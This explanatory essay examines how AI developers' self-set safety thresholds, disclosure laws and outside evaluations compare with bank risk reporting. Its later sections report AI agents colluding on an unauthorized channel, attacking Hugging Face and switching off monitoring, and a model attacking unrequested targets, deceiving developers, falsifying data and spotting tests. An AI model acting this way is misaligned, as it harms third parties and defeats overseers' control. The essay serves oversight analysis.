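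The deeper problem was that banks had almost stopped making the kind of loan the survey asked about. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that about a dozen banks had submitted answers for one version of LIBOR every working day of the previous year, but had made only fifteen loans of the relevant kind between them. With so few loans to compare, a bank could defend a range of answers on most days and choose the one that suited it. It was also hard to prove that any one answer was dishonest. In 2025 Britain's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known of the LIBOR traders, because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether his submissions were honest.

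Regulators first tried to improve the survey by supervising it and asking banks to base their answers on real loans where they could, but later abandoned it. Most versions of LIBOR ended in 2021, and the last dollar panel closed in June 2023. Its main American replacement, SOFR, is an average of real overnight loans secured by US government debt. These loans total more than a trillion dollars a day, so a single bank would struggle to move the rate.

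When SOFR replaced LIBOR, regulators got a rate they could trust, but it measured something different. LIBOR was supposed to include the risk that a bank might fail, which SOFR, a rate for secured overnight loans, hardly includes. AI policymakers face the same temptation. The total computing power a developer uses is much easier to verify than how dangerous its models are, so a rule based on computing power would be more trustworthy but less relevant to the danger.

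Threshold decisions resemble LIBOR submissions in that a range of answers is often defensible. When Anthropic can't be confident whether a model gives novices "significant" help, either answer might be honest, and a company could choose the one that suits its launch date. The direction of the bias is less predictable than it was for banks, because no bank wanted to look like a bad credit risk in 2008, but an AI company may not mind if its newest model seems alarmingly capable.

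### Conditions in which self-set numbers stayed informative

Self-reported numbers can still be accurate. The banks in these studies estimated default well when the estimate had no effect on their capital requirements, and less well when it did. For German loans where it had no such effect, predictions closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in the following years, as one would hope in a recovering economy.

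The same dilemma came up when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A threshold without consequences may get more honest results, but it doesn't restrain anyone. Separating the tests from the release decision would help a little. A developer could publish test results on a fixed schedule, well before it decides on a release, so that the people who run the tests aren't also deciding whether a launch goes ahead the next week.

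Banks with plenty of capital also reported risk more accurately. Behn and colleagues found that banks with a capital ratio above 16.7 percent did not understate risk and even overstated it slightly. Similarly, an AI developer with a long lead and a lot of cash has less to gain from a lenient assessment, though it can still be in a hurry. Nobody has enough cases to test this for AI.

An outside benchmark also seems to help. About one in a thousand of the German borrowers had a credit rating from an independent agency. The understatement was smaller for them, possibly because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Similarly, in 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* noticed that some banks' LIBOR submissions looked too low compared with the cost of insuring their debts against default, which traders set in an open market. The newspaper could make this comparison because the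 organizers published each bank's submission every day, and it would have learned much less from an average alone.

Some numbers are more reliable because a company needs them to run its business. A bank can hold less capital if it underestimates a borrower's risk in its report to the supervisor, but it loses money if it makes the same mistake when setting the interest rate. In the German data, interest rates reflected the extra risk that the official estimates left out. Plosser and Santos found that risk estimates explained loan prices less well at banks with little capital than at better-capitalized banks.

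For AI developers, this suggests looking at how a company protects itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay to monitor their own models at work, and neither would slow its own engineers down without a reason. If a developer told the public that a model was low-risk but kept it away from its own code, that precaution would reveal more about the developer's view of the risk than its public statement. This evidence is limited to harms the company itself could suffer. A company has no comparable reason to reveal what it thinks about the risk of a biological attack on strangers.

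### Testing an estimate against events that rarely happen

The researchers could show that the banks understated risk because borrowers default often enough to test the banks' predictions. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans in the safest German group. If its model predicts 6 defaults in a year and 53 companies default, one year of records is enough to show that the model is wrong, and the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

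Suppose a developer says that its models have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, when the true chance is one in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent if the developer were right, and it is still 90 percent at the true risk. An outsider who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still give the higher one a 48 percent chance of being right, so the first clear evidence against the developer's estimate could be a catastrophe.

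Developers can collect evidence on smaller, more frequent events. They could predict how many attempts to get past their safeguards will succeed, or how many planted harmful actions their monitors will miss, and publish the predictions before counting the results. This form of backtesting would expose a developer whose estimates were consistently too optimistic. It wouldn't show whether the estimates hold in worse conditions. The 16 trading banks, which got new data every day, had far fewer breaches than expected for five years, then more than twice as many as expected during the crisis.

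Thresholds also make misreporting harder to spot than a bank's capital formula does. A bank gains from every small reduction in its risk estimates, so understatement shows up across thousands of loans. A developer gains from understating a model's score only when that moves the model from just above a threshold to just below it, but the gain is then large. Misreporting would therefore show up as a suspicious number of results that fall barely short of a threshold, as Opus 4.5's did of Anthropic's warning level. One such result doesn't prove misreporting, and with only a handful of major models a year, it would take a long time to tell a pattern from luck.

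The German banks were also supervised more thoroughly than AI developers are, which makes their results more worrying for AI. The banks had to use their models internally for three years before supervisors would approve them, and had to validate them every year afterwards, but the banks still understated risk. An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that adding a checker may not be enough if the AI developer chooses and pays that person.

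The comparison with banks may be too harsh on AI companies in one respect. A bank's shareholders can lose only what they invested, and governments often rescue failing banks, so much of the damage from an understated risk falls on others. The people who run an AI company would not escape a global catastrophe, so they have a reason to want accurate estimates of the worst outcomes, even when they don't publish them. That reason is much weaker for disasters that would be terrible for a city or a country but that the company would survive.

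## What disclosure rules bring out

AI developers know much more about their models than they publish. In theory, outsiders can still learn something when a company stays silent, because its silence may reveal that it has something to hide. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that make it harder for developers to withhold information, though the rules work better for some kinds of information than for others.

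### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. They considered a seller who can hide facts but, unlike the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, cannot lie about them. A used-car dealer, for example, can show a buyer the mechanic's report or withhold it.

Suppose again that a model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that each developer wants outsiders to think its model's risk is low. Each can publish the true figure or say nothing. If outsiders took silence to mean an average risk of 50, every developer with a figure below 50 would publish it. The silent ones would then have risks between 50 and 100, so outsiders would raise their estimate to 75. Developers between 50 and 75 would now publish too, and the estimate would rise to 87.5. This continues until every developer except the very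 worst has published, even though no law requires it.

The argument works only if outsiders know that the developer has the figure. If it may never have measured the risk, silence has an innocent explanation, and a developer with a bad result can hide behind it. The effect is large even when outsiders are fairly sure:

| Chance, in outsiders' view, that the developer knows its risk | Developers stay silent if their risk is above |
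|---|---|
| 50% | 59 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 100 |

The right-hand figure is also the risk outsiders should estimate when a developer discloses nothing. At even odds, they would therefore estimate a risk of 59 for a silent developer whose actual risk is 95.

False statements must also carry a penalty, or a developer with a high risk could publish a low figure. And publishing must do the developer little harm. If it hurts a developer as much as 10 extra points of perceived risk would, perhaps because rivals learn from it, developers with risks above 80 keep quiet. If it hurts as much as 25 points would, all those above 50 keep quiet.

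### Silence about budgets and about thresholds

Safety budgets meet these conditions poorly. There is no standard method for calculating the share spent on safety, so outsiders can't assume that a developer has calculated its own or be sure which figures would be bad news. Anthropic's publication of its 6 percent figure makes its rivals' silence slightly more informative, because a rival that knew it spent 15 percent by the same definition would have a reason to say so. But a rival that hasn't done the calculation would also say nothing.

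A penalty for lying wouldn't stop a developer from reporting the most flattering of several truthful figures for its safety share, and a detailed breakdown of compute could help its rivals.

Thresholds come closer to meeting the conditions. A developer that has promised to test its models must either have results or have broken its promise, so outsiders can reasonably ask for them. Silence is harder to interpret when a company has promised nothing. In a comparison of eight developers' 2025 policies, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have had worrying results, or they may never have looked for any. Not having looked isn't reassuring either, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the models are.

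### What developers must publish or file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

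California's disclosure duty applies as soon as a developer makes a model available to others for use, whatever it calls the release. The law therefore doesn't let a developer delay disclosing bad news by labelling a release "experimental". In March 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under that label and published its model card about three weeks later.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with an earlier version of the act, which set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version would also have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments negotiated with the governor brought the act much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts. Illinois has since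 passed a broadly similar law.

The European code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. The code relies more on confidential filing than the American laws do. The EU's AI Office receives documents that the public may see only in summary.

| | California | New York | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
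| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Framework | Published and reviewed every year | As in California | Unredacted copy to the AI Office |
| Risk results for a new model | Summary published by release | As in California | Report to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed to manage the risk |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
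| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | As in California | Sent to the AI Office with reasons |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalties apply to missing documents, false statements about risk and breaches of the developer's own framework, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). The California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments shows that an earlier draft allowed fines of up to $10 million. The maximum fine for one violation is now about $1 million, which equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its average of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. The European maximum rises with a developer's turnover and would be $900 million for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion.

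None of these rules requires a developer to disclose what it spends on safety. California's ten subjects don't include money, staff or computing power. The European code asks signatories to give the people responsible for risk enough of all three, but it doesn't require them to publish the amounts. In November 2026 a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A developer could comply without disclosing what share of its computing power goes to safety.

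### Bound to their own text

California lets a developer choose its own thresholds but requires it to comply with what it has written. The developer must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but it can report that it uses very little.

The European code requires signatories to give more reasoning. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase, they must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", justify why their approach ensures safety and leave a margin for error. For instance, if a developer's limit were a score of 60 on some test and the test could be wrong by 10 points, the developer would have to act at 50. The developer still chooses the limit, but has to defend it to a regulator. The institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained in its 2025 framework how it arrived at its thresholds.

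A law that enforces a company's own promises makes precise promises riskier. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing in 2024 broke one of its own rules. Under California's current law, such a lapse could lead to a fine, while a competitor that had promised only to test "regularly" would not face that risk. Every company that revises its framework from now on therefore has an incentive to make vaguer promises. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the law influenced the decision.

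An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting on harmful aims of its own, and that the company hadn't applied them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

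The duty to give reasons for a change has a similar limit. A Californian developer has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text and its justification. If it loosened a safeguard eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025, it could lawfully wait until three weeks after the launch to explain why. Anthropic's own same-day rule is stricter.

The ban on misleading statements comes closer than any other part of the law to the theory's second condition. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. Late in the drafting, legislators added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Some such exception is probably necessary, because honest experts disagree about these models. But the ban does more to stop developers from inventing results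 than from running lenient tests, because they can report the results of a lenient test accurately.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and says enforcement would probably depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law produces disclosure of intent, while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires a developer to hire one.

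Whistleblowers are the best of these substitutes because they can see what a company has left out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, and that one of them removed contractors. Contractors matter for thresholds because a developer may hire them to test its models, and they could be the first to learn that a published result was too favorable. Newsom's panel wants to extend protection to contractors and former employees.

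### Incidents that fall outside the definition

Incident reports could be the most useful product of these laws because they describe events rather than intentions. But California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is killed or hurt. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

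OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under this definition. No injuries are known, and the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to qualify. The deception category might apply, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. According to the legislature's analysis, a late amendment to the bill restricted some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which rules out many near misses.

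The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the harm that developers' own thresholds address. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that an unguarded model would add $68 billion a year in cybercrime. That total would come from a great many attacks, and none would count if each did less than $1 billion of damage. Attacks that people carry out with a model's help would not count either, because the cyber category covers only models acting without meaningful human oversight.

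The public also gets the least information about models that a company uses only internally. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The best-known failure so far, the Hugging Face attack, involved two models, one of which was unreleased.

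Newsom's panel recommended wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also concluded that the state should set baseline standards rather than leave them to companies, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

### How well the rules and earlier promises have worked

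California designed its law around "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for not writing thresholds into a statute, at least while nobody knows where they should be.

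In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) judged the law a critical first step. They see its main purpose as producing evidence, since governments risk either entrenching bad rules by acting too early or waiting too long. They say California has to strengthen the network of people able to evaluate models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Much depends on decisions the state has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be. The report is guidance for officials and doesn't establish whether the law has made any developer safer. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports, which suggests that few people do this work.

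The evidence is better on what companies did before disclosure was compulsory. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) examined eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It turned each commitment into specific criteria and scored the companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

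A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, outsiders should assume the worst about all eleven. That would be too harsh for security, where companies have a decent reason to say little, but more reasonable for commitments such as publishing test results, which a company can hardly keep in secret. The scores also show that a widely reported public promise at the White House was not enough to get companies to disclose the information.

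### What changes when investors can sue

A company that sells shares to the American public faces a stronger penalty for false statements than any AI law imposes. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so they have a reason to ask for the evidence behind a number before it goes into the documents.

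Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $50 each, and the price falls to $40 when investors learn that the developer overstated its safety spending. The buyers could claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A precise safety figure would therefore be more credible in a prospectus than in a blog post.

The same liability gives a company a reason to leave the figure out, as Anthropic did in its draft. An omission is usually lawful unless a rule requires the information or its absence makes another statement misleading. Companies can also phrase their claims as opinions. If a company sincerely says "we believe our safeguards are adequate" and turns out to be wrong, it is hard to sue over the error alone, although the statement can mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it.

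A company that warns investors about a danger protects itself from the complaint that it hid the danger, so its lawyers will include every risk they can think of. Long passages about catastrophe in a prospectus are weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless one would include them too. A warning may not protect the company if it says something "could" happen when it already has, since American courts have sometimes treated such warnings as misleading. Specific admissions about past events therefore carry more weight than general warnings about the future.

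Securities law also protects only investors. If a false claim about biological safeguards never affected the share price, investors would have no loss to recover, no matter how much danger the claim created for everyone else.

### The case for publishing less

Some secrecy makes people safer, because a detailed account of the weapon-making steps a model can help with would be useful to someone planning to make a weapon. Meta withheld the details of its threat scenarios from its 2025 framework for this reason. Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected bodies, such as government AI safety institutes. Publishing a list of what a monitor misses would also help people get past it.

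California lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a redaction was justified. Trade secrets are the most doubtful of these grounds, because almost anything about how a company tests and trains its models could be valuable to a rival. A developer could publish a threshold and the model's result but keep the test questions secret, which would protect the test while still showing how close the model came to the threshold.

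More awkwardly, disclosure can be used against the company that makes it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". The report mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices, so the older laws may cost the company more than SB 53 would.

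Part of his case comes from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The suit also cites OpenAI research from a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI answered that it was being singled out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. Other developers could conclude from the suit that they should publish less.

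That conclusion is too simple, because the suit also attacks OpenAI for a lack of transparency and calls its safety promises deceptive. A company that disclosed less might still have been sued. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and a subpoena can reach documents that a company never meant to publish. But an investigator needs some reason to send one, so a company has the most to lose from disclosing an incident, and is safest keeping quiet, when nobody outside the company has noticed it.

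American aviation deals with this problem by rewarding reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. California exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests, which spares developers some embarrassment, but it doesn't promise leniency to a company that reports its own failure. Such a promise would need to exclude deliberate violations and accidents, as the aviation scheme does. Otherwise a developer could break its own framework on purpose, launch the model and then report itself to avoid a penalty.

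## Checks by outside evaluators and auditors

Disclosure laws can make a developer publish its safety claims, but someone still has to check them. A few small organizations do most of this work, including METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does similar work. These evaluators have found real faults in the companies' evidence, though they usually work at the developer's invitation and on terms it has agreed to.

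### What an outsider can check

A developer makes four kinds of claim that an outsider might want to check, and each requires different access.

| Claim | Access needed | Has an outsider had it? |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | The same version of the model, with safeguards on and off, its written reasoning, and enough time | Often, but usually for days and sometimes without the reasoning |
| A judgment that a model is below a threshold | The unpublished evidence and the staff who weighed it | Partly, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report |
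| Compliance with the framework | Records of what the company did across all its systems | Only for particular safeguards |
| Safety spending | Computing logs, staff records and accounts | No known case |

Test results are the easiest to check because an evaluator can run its own tests, but access varies between companies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. Without it, a tester cannot as easily tell whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

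The version an evaluator tests may also differ from the one the public gets. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

Compliance is harder to check because an outsider may not know where to look. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. An evaluator who tested the public version of Claude would have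 found the filters working.

No outsider is known to have audited a developer's safety spending, including Anthropic's 6 percent figure.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

The most detailed outside check of a threshold judgment concerns Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk that this model, or any weaker one it had made, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, which had access to unpublished material, examined that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

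Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it is the field the company understands best. It argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Its models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met this threshold, but five had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. One of them never directly said that the model fell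 short, but Anthropic counted that person as having said so.

METR found several faults in the survey, including that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result even though the respondents were seriously worried.

Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some people had misread the question and answered too high, and others had misread it and answered too low, the follow-up would have corrected only the high answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

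The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level in question, its introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

METR's own research gave it another reason for doubt. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. People who misjudge how a tool affects their own work may also misjudge what a new model could do with three months of improvements.

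Even a better survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator, but Anthropic had not argued for this or supplied evidence. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction while AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field since its release.

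Anthropic could not have used the second of these reasons when it decided to release Opus 4.6. It released the model on 5 February, METR began its official review on 6 March, and Anthropic received the finished review on 27 April, 81 days after the release. The same problem affected METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic about another danger from Opus 4.6 but would have been less confident without evidence from weeks of public use, which could come too late if a model were dangerous.

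METR delivered two versions of its automation review on the same day. The original assessed Anthropic's report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two expected corrections: stating that one participant had never directly answered, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore dropped one significant objection and one minor one, leaving none about how Anthropic presented the evidence. It kept its objections to the survey and still found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic would need a new survey to strengthen that evidence.

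METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent". It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much it spends on different research inputs.

The review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted sensitive information, but it did neither. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact information but not veto publication. Another weakness, which METR acknowledged after an earlier review, is that its method relies on the company answering in good faith, and a company determined to manipulate the process could probably do so.

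### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 allowed outsiders to study an actual failure instead of a company's argument that one was unlikely. METR and Redwood Research both investigated the attack and published reports in August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents taking a difficult hacking test from OpenAI had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack. METR judged that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

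OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern only hacking ability, so a report that assessed models against them would probably have missed this coordination. OpenAI has since built tests for such behavior. In one, an agent finds a message board with instructions to do things such as disclose private information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 percent of the time and Astra never did.

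The investigation came too late to prevent anything, and it depended on people inside OpenAI. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three had been closely involved with METR's report. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make the next investigation harder.

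### What testers concluded about GPT-6 Astra

Several outside organizations tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. The table combines OpenAI's account of their work with the testers' own disclosures.

| Tester | Main finding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out | Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated |
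| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task; GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 | Three days of testing |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Astra got about 58 percent on a virology test, the best score SecureBio had seen | Four business days of testing |
| Irregular, a security company | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | Measures ability, not behavior |

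AISI placed Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions to gain their trust. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

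The attacks are hard to interpret. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI pointed out that, before real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

OpenAI called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison depends on the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55 percent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in AISI's simulations, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. OpenAI's test used two planted targets and AISI's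 used a simulated internet, and neither is a general measure of how well a model respects limits.

AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems rated at about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It followed instructions about how to shape its written reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Sol. AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra would succeed and made no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall.

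None of the testers in OpenAI's account certified Astra as safe. In 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at another, Astra's reasoning included statements that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. SecureBio and Irregular mostly measured Astra's capabilities, so their results could not establish how it would behave.

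Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, says testers told OpenAI that they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". This claim goes further than Apollo's statement, which covered Apollo's tests of the model but not OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying mainly on its own evidence. It had replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. It also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment tests to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Doing better than Sol is a weaker standard than meeting a fixed limit, especially since Sol did badly on several of these tests.

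### Evaluators' doubts about their own methods

Other evaluators share Apollo's caution. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said researchers have not worked out how to properly evaluate even the simplest kind of AI. She said evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, because more things can affect the result.

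Models may also treat evaluators differently from other people. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious when the request seemed to come from an employee of an AI laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models' reasoning sometimes showed they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

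An evaluator could avoid this by sampling what models do in ordinary use, when they have less reason to suspect a test. Steinhardt objects that such sampling finds problems only after they have begun.

Lack of time makes these difficulties worse. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to evaluate Astra in five days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it was given only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

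An evaluator that refuses to give an opinion it can't support is being honest, but its refusal doesn't affect a release unless somebody requires an assessment first. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model without one.

The tests still have some value despite these doubts. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce says that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety, but that it is hard to know at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient.

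### Who chooses, pays and silences the evaluator

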